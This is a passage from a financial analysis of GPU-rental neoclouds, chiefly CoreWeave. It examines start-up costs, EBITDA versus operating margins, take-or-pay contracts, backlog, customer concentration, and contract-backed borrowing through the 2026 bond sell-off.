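A new site costs money before it earns any. The neocloud pays 10% to 20% of the price when it orders the servers, which then take 8 to 16 weeks to arrive, according to Burch and Margulies. Rent starts once the landlord hands over the building. The neocloud then pays for electricity and staff while technicians install the racks, connect the network and test the cluster. The customer usually starts paying only after it accepts the capacity.

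Suppose this takes three months in the example cluster. The owner pays $1,000 of rent per chip and perhaps $750 for staff, power and other costs, half the normal rate. The $60,000 also earns nothing for those three months, which costs another $1,500 at 10% a year. The total is $3,250 per chip. To earn it back over a five-year contract, the owner has to charge about 10 cents an hour more.

Ten cents can have a large effect on quarterly profit, because accounting rules put most start-up costs in the quarter in which they occur. Suppose a neocloud has 100,000 chips on the example's terms and spreads their cost over six years. Each quarter it has $583 million of revenue and $83 million of operating profit, a margin of 14%. Now it opens sites for another 40,000 chips, which cost $70 million and bring in nothing for one quarter. Operating profit drops to about $13 million and the margin to 2%,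 although every contract is as good as before. If the company opened sites at that pace every quarter, its reported margins would stay poor for as long as it grew.

CoreWeave's recent accounts fit this pattern. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay, fell from 15.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, then recovered to 10.4% in the third. Under standard accounting rules, which count share-based pay as an expense, the company made an operating loss in every quarter from the fourth of 2025 through the second of 2026.

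The drop in the company-wide margin could come from start-up costs, lower prices on older contracts or higher rents.

### What EBITDA leaves out

Companies with a lot of equipment like to report EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets like software and patents). For a neocloud, EBITDA leaves out the cost of the chips, by far its largest expense.

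In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's revenue was about $1.37 billion. Finviz, a financial data site, gives its adjusted EBITDA and operating income for the same quarter, and Dina gives the net loss:

| Measure | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | $838 million | 61% |
| Adjusted operating income | $217 million | 16% |
| Operating income | $52 million | 4% |
| Net loss | $110 million | −8% |

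Almost all of the $621 million difference between the first two rows is depreciation and amortisation, which equalled 45% of revenue. Share-based pay accounts for most of the drop from the second row to the third. Interest of $310 million turned the small operating profit into a loss, which tax and other items reduced.

EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is hard to justify for AI chips because the owner may have to replace them within a few years to stay in business. The usual defence is that depreciation isn't a cash payment, since the company has already bought the equipment, and that an estimate of the equipment's life shouldn't obscure how much cash it now brings in. That argument is reasonable for a pipeline that will run for 40 years. In the example cluster, however, about nine tenths of the EBITDA earned over five years only pays back what the owner spent on the equipment.

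EBITDA can still be useful. A lender whose loan ends before the customer's contract does can reasonably focus on the cash the contract produces, which EBITDA approximates. EBITDA also lets investors compare neoclouds that depreciate the same chips over different periods.

EBITDA is a poor basis for comparing companies that rent their buildings with companies that own them. Rent lowers EBITDA because it is a running cost, while an owner's building costs appear as depreciation and interest, which EBITDA excludes. If the cluster's owner in the example had bought the building, its EBITDA margin would be about 74% rather than 57%, although owning the building might cost it just as much as renting.

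### Management's reply

CoreWeave's managers treat the low margins as temporary, lasting until new sites bring in revenue. They had planned for adjusted operating margins to reach double digits in the fourth quarter of 2026, and chief executive Michael Intrator announced in November that they had done so a quarter early. Wheatley reports that the company then raised its forecast of adjusted operating income for the year to between $1.275 billion and $1.375 billion. Three months before, the forecast was between $960 million and $1.15 billion. The new forecast implies $747 million to $847 million in the fourth quarter, about twice as much as in the third.

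These numbers partly support the claim. In the second quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion and a net loss of $626 million (Fortune, 2026). The loss was slightly less than its net interest expense of $640 million, so the company roughly broke even before interest. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $1.08 billion and adjusted operating income by about $250 million, so CoreWeave kept about 23 cents of each extra dollar of revenue before interest and share-based pay.

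If a 23% operating margin is typical of a mature contract, the return is moderate. The example cluster would have that margin at a price of $3.10 if its owner spread the cost over six years. At the same price, an investor would earn 10% over five years if the cluster were worth nothing at the end.

The third quarter is an imperfect test, though, because prices rose at the same time. CoreWeave's managers said prices rose about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. They attributed part of the higher margin to short-term contracts but did not say how much revenue those contracts brought in. Raising the rental price of a chip that is already running adds almost no cost, so nearly all of the increase should become profit. Only 23 cents of each extra dollar of revenue did, so either most of the new revenue must have come with new costs for chips, rent and power,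 or start-up costs at other sites must have used up some of the gain.

Even a mature contract has to cover the interest on the money CoreWeave borrowed to buy the chips. The company expects to owe $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter, more than the operating income it forecasts for that quarter. Dina quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

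Profits broken down by contract age would settle much of this argument, since they would separate sites that have been billing for a year from sites that opened last month. Without them, the best test would be a period in which CoreWeave added little capacity, but at the end of September 2026 it still had about 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power to switch on, nearly three years' worth at the pace it expects for 2026.

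## The contracts and the customers behind them

CoreWeave can borrow for sites that aren't running yet because customers sign contracts for the capacity in advance. Committed contracts brought in 98% of its revenue in 2025, up from 88% in 2023, according to its annual report. The rest came from on-demand customers, who pay for what they use each month.

Committed contracts are take-or-pay, and their initial terms are generally one to six years. The customer must pay for the chips even if they sit idle, but only once the neocloud has delivered them in working order.

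### From order to first bill

A large customer usually signs a master services agreement, which sets the general terms, and an order form, which fixes what the customer is buying, for how long and at what price. The order form matters more to an investor. CoreWeave has filed its master agreements with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, with some passages blacked out and the schedules omitted. Meta signed its master agreement in December 2023 and placed an order worth up to $14.2 billion under it in September 2025.

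CoreWeave generally buys equipment only to fill customers' orders. Its current customers specify Nvidia GPUs, so it can't switch to a cheaper chip later. Sites take longer to arrange, and CoreWeave expects to sign long-term power contracts for some new ones before it has customers for them.

Many customers pay part of the price up front. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its $9.7 billion contract with IREN, or about $1.9 billion. On the example cluster's terms, 20% of five years' revenue is $23,300 per chip, which equals a full year's rent and covers 39% of the owner's $60,000 cost. If the customer gets the prepayment back as equal deductions from its bills over the five years, the owner invests $36,700 of its own or borrowed money, and its return rises from 3.5% to 5.7% a year. Its profit stays at about $6,500.

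CoreWeave seems to credit prepayments at roughly that pace. It began 2025 with $4.1 billion of deferred revenue, which is money billed for service not yet provided, and recognized $780 million of it, or 19%, as revenue during the year.

CoreWeave's deferred revenue doubled to $8.2 billion in 2025, but the revenue that customers had signed for quadrupled, so prepayments fell from about 27% of signed future revenue to about 13%. Customers with strong credit can probably refuse to pay much in advance, and CoreWeave may not yet have billed the prepayments on its newest contracts. The trend may have reversed since. In November 2026 chief executive Michael Intrator said he expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the next three months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). That is more than twice the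 increase in deferred revenue in all of 2025.

24/7 Wall St. notes that customers' prepayments do not show up as debt, but they are still a liability because CoreWeave owes the customers computing time. When the service comes more than a year after the payment, accounting rules can also require CoreWeave to treat part of the arrangement as a loan and record interest on it. CoreWeave generally gives refunds only if it commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, or if it becomes insolvent, so customers may demand their money back when the company is least able to pay.

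Billing normally starts after the customer has tested and accepted the cluster. Some contracts begin on a fixed date and others when CoreWeave delivers the capacity, which matters a great deal if the building is late.

### Five years of monthly bills

At $2.80 an hour, the customer in the example owes about $2,040 a month for each chip, no matter how much it uses the chip. CoreWeave spreads the revenue evenly over the contract's term.

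The customer pays less if the service falls short. If a contract promises 99% availability and the cluster is available only 97% of the time in one month, a credit for the missing 2% would be worth about $41 per chip. Credits of that size do little harm, but a cluster that keeps failing could put the neocloud in breach of contract. The example cluster leaves 5% of hours unpaid, worth about $1,200 per chip each year, which gives the owner some room for credits.

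Some contracts also let CoreWeave resell capacity that the customer has reserved. CoreWeave subtracts an estimate for this capacity from the revenue it expects, which suggests that a resale reduces the original customer's bill. During a shortage, this helps a customer that ordered too much, but it is worth little in a surplus because CoreWeave would struggle to find another buyer.

A few customers receive an upfront incentive. When OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave in March 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, CoreWeave agreed to give it $350 million of shares. The shares were in effect a discount of about 3%, and CoreWeave records payments like this as a reduction in revenue over the life of the contract.

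CoreWeave's terms make it hard for a customer to get a refund just because it has changed its mind, but the customer owes nothing more once the contract ends. Some contracts include an option to extend, which is worth most to the customer if market prices have risen above the contract price. If prices have fallen, the customer can leave or ask for a lower price, so the neocloud gains little from granting the option.

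### When the building is late

In November 2025, a developer fell behind on data centres for CoreWeave, which shows how these terms work when data centres are late. CoreWeave had forecast 2025 revenue of $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion, and its actual revenue was $5.13 billion.

It lost so little partly because the customer agreed to later dates. The start clause decides what happens when a customer is less accommodating. Suppose that the example cluster opens six months late, with its chips already paid for:

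- If the five years start on delivery, the owner still collects $66,500 per chip after running costs, only six months later. At a 10% required return, the wait costs about $3,000.
- If the contract ends on a fixed date, the owner has only four and a half years of income. It collects about $59,900, slightly less than it spent on the equipment.

CoreWeave's accounting measure of future revenue excludes amounts the company may never earn because of late delivery, so delays must cost it money under at least some of its contracts.

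The customer also had little reason to leave in November 2025. CoreWeave's managers said on that month's earnings call that demand far exceeded available capacity, so a customer that cancelled would have had to wait for chips elsewhere. In a surplus, the same customer could use a missed delivery date to demand a lower price. IREN has disclosed that Microsoft can terminate its contract with IREN if IREN misses its delivery dates. Short-term rental prices have fallen since Nebius's sites began to run late, so customers waiting for those sites may have more reason to bargain now.

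### A service rather than a lease

CoreWeave accounts for its customer contracts as services, not leases, even though a customer that pays a fixed monthly fee for five years for a cluster built to its order looks a lot like a tenant. Under American accounting rules, a contract is a lease only if it gives the customer control of an identified asset. CoreWeave says its customers generally don't have that control, because it chooses which servers to use as long as it meets its promises on quality and availability.

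This argument is strongest for customers that use a modest share of a large site and weaker for a customer that takes thousands of connected chips in one building. Under the rules, a supplier's right to substitute equipment counts only if the supplier could use it in practice and would benefit from doing so. Moving a huge training cluster to another site would be expensive for both sides.

How CoreWeave classifies its customer contracts doesn't change the cash, but it could change the accounts considerably. CoreWeave assumes that its chips last six years, so a five-year contract covers 83% of their accounting life. When CoreWeave leases an asset from someone else, it treats a lease that covers more than 75% of the asset's life as a finance lease, which is close to a purchase. If the same test applied to its customer contracts, it might have to record the chips as sold to the customer and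 book much of the revenue at the start.

Customers also benefit when a contract is treated as a service rather than a lease. A lease of more than a year would put an asset and a matching liability on the customer's balance sheet. Although the customer has to pay either way, a service contract normally appears only as a future commitment in the notes to the customer's accounts.

### Backlog and remaining performance obligations

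CoreWeave calculates its remaining performance obligations (RPO) by taking the contract price of services it has yet to deliver and subtracting its estimates of service credits, revenue lost to late delivery and reserved capacity that it may resell. In its fourth-quarter 2025 results, CoreWeave (2026) defines backlog as RPO plus other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts, provided it delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

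At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's backlog exceeded its remaining performance obligations (RPO) by $6.1 billion, which was revenue that management expected but the accounting rules left out of RPO. A year earlier the two were nearly equal, at about $15 billion each. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives a backlog of $132.5 billion for September 2026. If RPO was still about nine tenths of backlog, it was around $120 billion.

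CoreWeave's backlog was $104 billion at the end of June, and the company signed more than $25 billion of further commitments early in the third quarter, according to the business news site Pulse 2.0 (2026). The backlog's rise to $132.5 billion, plus the revenue CoreWeave earned in the quarter, implies about $32 billion of new commitments in three months.

The RPO at the end of 2025 came with a timetable:

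| Period | Share of RPO | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 43% | $26.1 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 38% | $23.1 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 2030 to 2032 | 19% | $11.5 billion | $3.8 billion |

The contracts CoreWeave had signed by then would bring in far less after 2029 than it earns now. New contracts have since added revenue in the later years, but a company with five-year contracts has to keep replacing them.

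The most likely reason a neocloud would fail to turn its backlog into revenue is that it doesn't have the capacity yet. CoreWeave's backlog in September 2026 was about nine times its annualized revenue. If its average contract lasts five years, the capacity already running can account for at most five of those nine years, or about $73 billion. At least $59 billion therefore depends on sites and chips that were not yet earning money. At the example cluster's ratio of revenue to capital, CoreWeave would need about $30 billion of equipment to earn that $59 billion, and less at the higher rental prices of 2026.

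CoreWeave has to raise most of that money from others, and it warns in its annual report that it might not get enough to meet its obligations to its largest customers. A neocloud that cannot finance a cluster loses the revenue from it and may also have to refund the prepayment.

Outages and cancellations would reduce the backlog as well, and some customers may be unable to pay. CoreWeave could also agree to lower prices to keep an important customer, which would shrink the backlog without anyone breaking a contract.

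A backlog shows little about profit, even if customers pay all of it. In the example cluster, each chip would add $116,500 to the backlog when the customer signed, but only $6,500 would remain after running costs and the price of the equipment, before interest.

### Why five years

CoreWeave's average contract length rose from four years to about five during 2025. The average is weighted, so a few very large contracts probably explain much of the increase. The example cluster shows why sellers want five years:

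| Contract length at $2.80 an hour | Equipment cost still to recover at the end |
|---|---|
| One year | $46,700 |
| Three years | $20,100 |
| Four years | $6,800 |
| Five years | none, with $6,500 left over |

The owner recovers its capital after about four and a half years. With a shorter contract at the same price, it would have to rent out used chips at an unknown price. Lenders also prefer customers whose promised payments cover the loan. The owner can accept a shorter contract if the price is higher. To earn 10%, the example cluster must rent for $4.10 an hour over three years, compared with $3.10 over five.

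Large buyers like the lower price, but they have reason not to sign for much more than five years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so by the sixth year a customer could be paying for equipment several generations old.

Companies that mostly run trained models for users often want contracts of a year or less. Their need for chips depends on how many users they will have next year, which they can't forecast well. Inference on single servers is also fairly easy to move to another provider, and a company stuck with old chips may have higher costs than a rival that rents new ones.

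At the GB300 prices that SemiAnalysis published in July 2026, renting 512 chips for a year at $6.75 per chip per hour costs about $30 million. A six-year contract cuts the hourly price by 41%, to $4.00, but commits the customer to about $108 million. That might be more than a start-up has ever raised, so a neocloud would have good reason to doubt its promise to pay.

Short contracts can also suit the owner when prices are high, as CoreWeave's three-to-six-month rentals did in 2026. Older chips suit such rentals well because earlier customers have already paid for much of the chips' cost.

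### The large contracts

Nearly all the largest published contracts run for about five years, and four buyers or fewer appear in most lists of them. Here are the main ones from 2025 and early 2026:

| Signed | Seller | Customer | Value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CoreWeave | OpenAI | up to $11.9 billion | five years |
| May 2025 | CoreWeave | OpenAI | up to $4 billion | to April 2029 |
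| September 2025 | Nebius | Microsoft | $17.4 billion, or up to $19.4 billion with extra capacity | to 2031 |
| September 2025 | CoreWeave | OpenAI | up to $6.5 billion | to May 2031 |
| September 2025 | CoreWeave | Meta | up to $14.2 billion | to December 2031 |
| November 2025 | IREN | Microsoft | $9.7 billion | five years |
| November 2025 | Nebius | Meta | about $3 billion | five years |
| March 2026 | Nebius | Meta | up to $27 billion | five years |

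The "up to" figures in this table are maximums, and the customer may pay less if the neocloud delivers late or provides less than the full amount. The contracts that run to 2031 also leave time to build the capacity. Meta's order lasts more than six years from signing, but CoreWeave earns nothing from capacity it hasn't yet installed.

### How much depends on a few customers

Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $3.4 billion, and no other customer reached 10%. Revenue was also concentrated in earlier years, with the top three customers supplying 73% in 2023 and the top two supplying 77% in 2024. About 85% of CoreWeave's revenue growth in 2025 came from existing customers.

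The backlog looks more diverse. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, made up 85% of it at the start of 2025, but by the end of the year no customer exceeded 35%. Revenue lags behind new contracts, so Microsoft's share of revenue should fall as the sites for Meta and OpenAI open.

Much of the improvement comes from replacing one big customer with two others. OpenAI's three contracts total $22.4 billion, about a third of the backlog at the end of 2025, and Meta's order is another fifth. Those shares are slightly too high if either customer had started paying by then, so the two together probably made up around half of the backlog.

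Concentration is at least as high at Nebius and IREN. Microsoft's contract with Nebius equals 45% of the future revenue that Nebius had signed by September 2026, close to Microsoft's share of IREN's backlog, although revenue already earned would lower both figures. An investor who owns shares in all three neoclouds is therefore less diversified than it seems, because all three would be hurt if Microsoft stopped renting.

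### Why hyperscalers rent, and what could stop them

Hyperscalers seem unlikely tenants for neoclouds, because the company with cheaper capital would normally own the equipment. Global Data Center Hub points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, while neoclouds have to raise money from outside.

Hyperscalers rent anyway mainly because a neocloud that already has a site with power can deliver capacity long before a new grid connection is ready. Even CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" in the second quarter of 2026, according to Intrator (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). A hyperscaler that turns customers away for lack of chips loses revenue and may lose the customers for good.

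Renting also appeals to hyperscalers for accounting reasons. A hyperscaler that buys chips has to report the spending immediately, at a time when investors are watching AI budgets closely. If it rents them as a service, the cost appears gradually as an operating expense.

Renting also lets the hyperscaler leave after five years, when the neocloud still has the old chips and often a lease on the building. A hyperscaler that needed a return of only 5% a year could run the example cluster itself for $2.87 an hour if the equipment were worth nothing after five years, slightly more than the $2.80 it would pay in rent. Building would be cheaper if the equipment were then worth more than about $3,100 per chip, or 5% of its cost. So at this price renting makes sense for a customer that expects chips to lose value fast, but the neocloud needs the equipment to be worth about $15,400 per chip to earn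 10%.

Hyperscalers would rent less once they had enough data centres of their own. They are spending heavily on them, and the power and construction delays that make neoclouds useful should ease as those projects open. CoreWeave's annual report lists customers' own infrastructure as a risk to its revenue and names several customers among its main competitors.

Hyperscalers' own chips could matter more. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips, partly to avoid paying Nvidia's margins. If such a chip did the same work and cut the example's bill for chips and servers by a third, from $48,000 to $32,000, the hyperscaler's cost would fall from $2.87 an hour to about $2.42. No neocloud with Nvidia chips at the example's cost could profitably charge that little. But customers of hyperscalers' clouds often want Nvidia chips because their software already runs on them, so the saving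 would apply mainly to the hyperscalers' own work.

Microsoft and Meta have so far kept adding to their contracts. In the fourth quarter of 2025, CoreWeave reported larger commitments from both of its existing hyperscaler cloud customers. But they did so during a shortage, when they had few alternatives. Because the contracts are take-or-pay, a change of mind would show up first in new orders and only years later in revenue.

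### Hyperscalers and laboratories as debtors

The value of a five-year contract depends on the customer's ability to pay for all five years. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating and could pay its neocloud bills from existing profits even if its AI products failed. The risk with such a customer is that it will enforce every delivery date and not renew.

OpenAI is a different kind of debtor because it has spent more than it earns and relies on investors to cover the difference. CoreWeave's annual report warns that financial trouble at customers, particularly young AI companies, could leave them unable to pay. A take-or-pay clause gives the neocloud a legal claim, but the neocloud may recover very little if the customer is insolvent.

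Suppose a laboratory rents the example cluster and stops paying after two years, and the owner immediately finds a new customer at $1.80 an hour. Over five years, the owner collects about $41,500 per chip after running costs, which is $18,500 less than the equipment cost. If the laboratory had prepaid 20%, the owner would still hold about $14,000 of that money when the payments stopped, reducing the shortfall to $4,500. A prepayment is therefore worth much more from a weak customer than from Microsoft, whose prepayment mostly saves the owner interest.

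Neoclouds can also charge laboratories more. If the chance of such a default were one in six, the average loss without a prepayment would be about $4,200 per chip compared with a customer that always paid. An extra 10 cents an hour would cover that loss on average, but a neocloud with one or two laboratories as customers would either be paid in full or lose a large part of its income at once.

The $1.80 is probably optimistic too. A large laboratory is most likely to fail when investors lose confidence in AI. Other customers would then be cutting back, and the laboratory's own chips would add to the supply. The neocloud would have to find new customers at falling prices while its lenders became more cautious.

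A contract with a hyperscaler can hide some of the same risk. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and resells the capacity to a laboratory, it owes the rent whatever happens to the laboratory. That protects the neocloud until the contract ends, but if the laboratory has failed by then, Microsoft has much less reason to renew.

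## Borrowing against contracts

A bank that lends to a neocloud shares the neocloud's biggest worry, that the customer won't pay for all five years of its contract. CoreWeave borrows separately against its large customers' contracts, so its lenders can base their decisions mainly on the credit of Microsoft or Meta and less on CoreWeave's.

CoreWeave repays a contract-backed loan with income from a particular set of customer contracts. If it fails to pay, the lenders have first claim on those contracts and on the chips that serve them. CoreWeave itself owes its parent-level debt, and those lenders have no claim on particular contracts. At the end of September 2026 it owed about $46.9 billion in total, a little under two fifths of it contract-backed.

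### How the money moves

In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan to build capacity for Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the Meta contracts backing the loan at $19 billion or more.

The borrower is a CoreWeave subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. CoreWeave puts the customer contract into a subsidiary like this one and sells it the chips, so the subsidiary's lenders don't have to share those assets with CoreWeave's other creditors.

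The subsidiary draws the money in stages as it buys equipment, so bankers call this a delayed draw term loan. The lenders commit the full amount at the start, but the subsidiary pays full interest only on what it has drawn. On a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in July 2025 to serve OpenAI, the fee on the undrawn part is 0.5% a year. Under the Meta loan, CoreWeave could borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the remaining $1 billion becomes available once the equipment is running steadily.

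When the customer starts to pay, the money goes into the subsidiary's account. The subsidiary pays the lenders first and passes the rest to CoreWeave. Each payment to the lenders includes some principal, so the debt shrinks as the chips age. With most corporate bonds, the company instead repays all the principal at maturity.

Lenders also protect themselves by requiring the subsidiary to keep some cash in reserve. In four of the seven loans that CoreWeave had by September 2026, a clause called a cash trap stops money from reaching the parent if CoreWeave breaches the customer contract so badly that the customer may terminate it. The Meta loan has a second cash trap that applies if CoreWeave itself goes bankrupt. CoreWeave has not disclosed that any of these clauses has been triggered.

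The Meta loan is also non-recourse, so the lenders can't demand repayment from CoreWeave if the subsidiary runs short of money. CoreWeave has guaranteed the other six loans, although its guarantee of the OpenAI loan covers only one of the two borrowers, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Those six loans made up about three quarters of the contract-backed debt in September, so repayment of most of that debt still depends partly on CoreWeave's own finances.

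### How much lenders will lend

Lenders size a loan mainly by the debt service coverage ratio, the cash a project earns in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Nishball and colleagues reported in July 2026 that banks want a ratio of at least 1.3 for clusters with an Nvidia backstop, particularly in the first few years. That usually allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's cost, a share known as the loan-to-value ratio.

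The example cluster earns about $13,300 per chip each year after running costs. Divided by 1.3, that supports $10,230 a year of interest and principal. If the loan lasts as long as the contract and the interest rate is 6%, five of these annual payments will repay a loan of about $43,100, or 72% of the $60,000 cost. At 10%, they will repay a loan of only $38,800, or 65%.

At 6%, the five years look like this for one chip:

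| Year | Cash after running costs | Interest | Principal | Left for the owner | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,300 | $2,590 | $7,650 | $3,070 | $35,450 |
| 2 | $13,300 | $2,130 | $8,100 | $3,070 | $27,350 |
| 3 | $13,300 | $1,640 | $8,590 | $3,070 | $18,760 |
| 4 | $13,300 | $1,130 | $9,110 | $3,070 | $9,650 |
| 5 | $13,300 | $580 | $9,650 | $3,070 | $0 |

At a ratio of 1.3, cash after running costs could fall by 23% before the owner missed a payment. Running costs hardly change when rent falls, so a 13% drop in rental income would be enough to cause that 23% fall. In the example, the lowest price that still covers the payments is about $2.43 an hour.

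The loan-to-value limit matters more when rental prices are high. At $3.10 an hour, a coverage ratio of 1.3 would allow a loan of 85% of the cost, but a lender with an 80% limit would lend only $48,000.

Individual loans vary considerably from these norms. CoreWeave's 2024 loan and a 2025 addition to it use a ratio of 1.40, which would cut the example's loan to about $40,000. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's contract-backed loans finance between 60% and 90% of the equipment, depending on the loan and the customer.

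Prepayments reduce what a neocloud can borrow. Where the terms are public, CoreWeave's loan agreements measure a contract's value after subtracting whatever the customer has already paid, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in a second article. Suppose the example's customer prepays 20%, or $23,300 per chip, and gets it back through lower bills. Yearly cash falls to about $8,600, and the loan it supports falls from $43,100 to $28,000. The prepayment therefore increases the total the owner raises by only about $8,200 per chip.

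### Whose credit sets the price

CoreWeave paid about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of the Meta loan. In July 2026, its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%, and Meta's five-year bonds yielded about 5%. Nishball and colleagues attribute the 0.9-point gap between the loan and Meta's bonds to execution risk, the chance that CoreWeave fails to build or run the cluster properly.

Lending against Meta's contract makes sense because the contract is take-or-pay. The lender has to judge CoreWeave's engineering and construction, but it doesn't need to predict how much people will pay for AI in 2030.

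Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rate CoreWeave as junk, or below investment grade, but Moody's rated the Meta loan A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade. That rating opens the loan to cautious investors such as insurers, and CoreWeave names insurance investors among its lenders.

The best evidence that the customer affects how much lenders will lend is a single loan, the September 2025 addition, which covers 90% of equipment costs for one group of contracts and 75% for another. Press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. The borrower, the date and the lenders' documents are the same, so the difference must come mostly from the customers.

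The loans' interest margins support the same conclusion. Most of the loans charge a margin above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars.

| Date | Customer | Maximum loan | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $2.6 billion | 4.00 points |
| September 2025 | reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI | $3.0 billion | 4.25 points |
| March 2026 | Meta | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points |
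| second quarter of 2026 | not disclosed | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points |
| December 2026 | Meta | $4.35 billion | 3.00 points |

CoreWeave took out the 2.25-point and 4.50-point loans only a few months apart, so its reputation can't explain the gap. It sold the 4.50-point loan to a wide group of investors, for half a point less than it first expected.

Nishball and colleagues write that lenders have almost no interest in neoclouds without a five-year contract with a highly rated customer, unless a company like Nvidia offers a backstop. A top neocloud would pay around 10% interest on an unsecured loan, and a smaller one would pay more. This helps explain why neoclouds keep signing with the same few giants, even though start-ups will pay higher prices for shorter rentals.

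The extra interest cut the pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4% in SemiAnalysis' model. For the example cluster, borrowing the same $43,100 at 10% rather than 6% costs about $5,700 more over five years, or 5% of revenue. The loss in SemiAnalysis' model is larger, probably because it assumed a larger loan or slower repayment.

How borrowing affects the owner depends on whether the chips earn more than the loan costs. The table assumes, as before, that the equipment is worth nothing after five years.

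| Rent per GPU-hour | Interest rate | Loan | Owner's own money | Owner's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 6% | $43,100 | $16,900 | about −3% |
| $2.80 | 10% | $38,800 | $21,200 | about −10% |
| $3.10 | 6% | $48,000 | $12,000 | about 24% |
| $3.10 | 10% | $46,100 | $13,900 | about 10% |

Without any loan, the cluster returns 3.5% at the lower price and 10% at the higher one. A low-interest loan greatly improves the owner's return on a decent contract but worsens it on a poor one. At $2.80, the lender is repaid in full with interest, while the owner loses some of its money unless the old chips still earn something.

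### When the contract is weaker or shorter than the loan

A customer might persuade a neocloud to accept a lower price partway through a contract. Under the 2025 addition, repayments stay at least as large as originally planned even if CoreWeave and the customer cut the contract price, unless the lenders agree otherwise. The money to cover any shortfall has to come from somewhere else, and CoreWeave is the guarantor.

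In August 2026 CoreWeave moved further from the usual pattern by taking out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, though the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). Kirkland & Ellis, which advised CoreWeave on the deal, describes the shorter contracts as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand (*Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility*, 2026).

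If the example's customer left after three years, the owner would still owe $18,760 per chip. It would then have to rent out each chip for at least $2.43 an hour for two more years to cover the running costs and repay the lenders. The real risk may be smaller, because three-year contracts usually pay more per hour and the lenders may have asked for faster repayment in the early years. CoreWeave left the repayment schedules out of the loan documents it filed, so outsiders can't check how quickly it must repay.

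### What CoreWeave itself owes

Contract-backed loans cover only part of CoreWeave's costs. Under the August loan, lenders fund at most 70% of each round of spending. CoreWeave has to find the rest, plus its overheads and the cost of opening new sites, and it has borrowed much of that money too.

| Debt at the end of September 2026 | Amount | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-backed loans | $17.6 billion | particular customer contracts |
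| Credit from equipment suppliers | $6.9 billion | CoreWeave's general funds |
| Notes, convertible notes and other borrowing | about $22.4 billion | CoreWeave's general funds |

Most of this debt is recent. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $8.0 billion of the increase came from contract-backed loans and $14.5 billion from notes and convertible notes.

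In December 2025 CoreWeave sold $2.6 billion of convertible notes at 1.75% interest. Investors accepted the low rate because they can exchange the notes for shares at about $107.80 each, which would be valuable if the share price rose well above that. The shares closed at $54.62 on December 3, 2026. If they were still at that price when the debt came due in 2031, CoreWeave would have to repay the notes in cash.

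CoreWeave told shareholders in its report for 2025 that its average cost of debt had fallen by more than three percentage points that year. Its first contract-backed loan, from 2023, had an effective interest rate of 15%, and the ones it arranged in 2025 cost about 9%. Its $846 million of interest in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to an annual rate of roughly 8% on its average debt.

The principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.18 billion to $10.97 billion in three months. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the 2027 total falls outside the contract-backed loans, so no particular customer's payments will cover that part.

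### The sell-off

In the spring of 2026, CoreWeave had little trouble selling unsecured debt. In April it raised $2.75 billion from 9.75% notes due in 2031, and it enlarged the first of these sales by $500 million while still talking to investors (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports more than $10 billion of unsecured and convertible debt for the second quarter as a whole. In Fortune (2026), Morningstar analyst Luke Yang pointed to steadily better interest rates and ratings on CoreWeave's contract-backed loans and said financing should not hold back neoclouds' growth.

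By October many investors had changed their minds. On October 14 CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day, pushing their yields above 15%, and its shares dropped about 15.5% in their worst day since February. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not identify one clear cause. A high inflation figure had raised interest rates on government debt that morning, and AI shares had already been weak for days.

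A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the company still pays the same interest and repays the same amount at the end. So CoreWeave's interest bill on its old notes didn't change, but new borrowing became much more expensive, including borrowing to replace old notes as they fall due. John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

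Intrator, the chief executive, disagreed. In a memo to staff on the day of the fall, he wrote that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of technology company and act irrationally.

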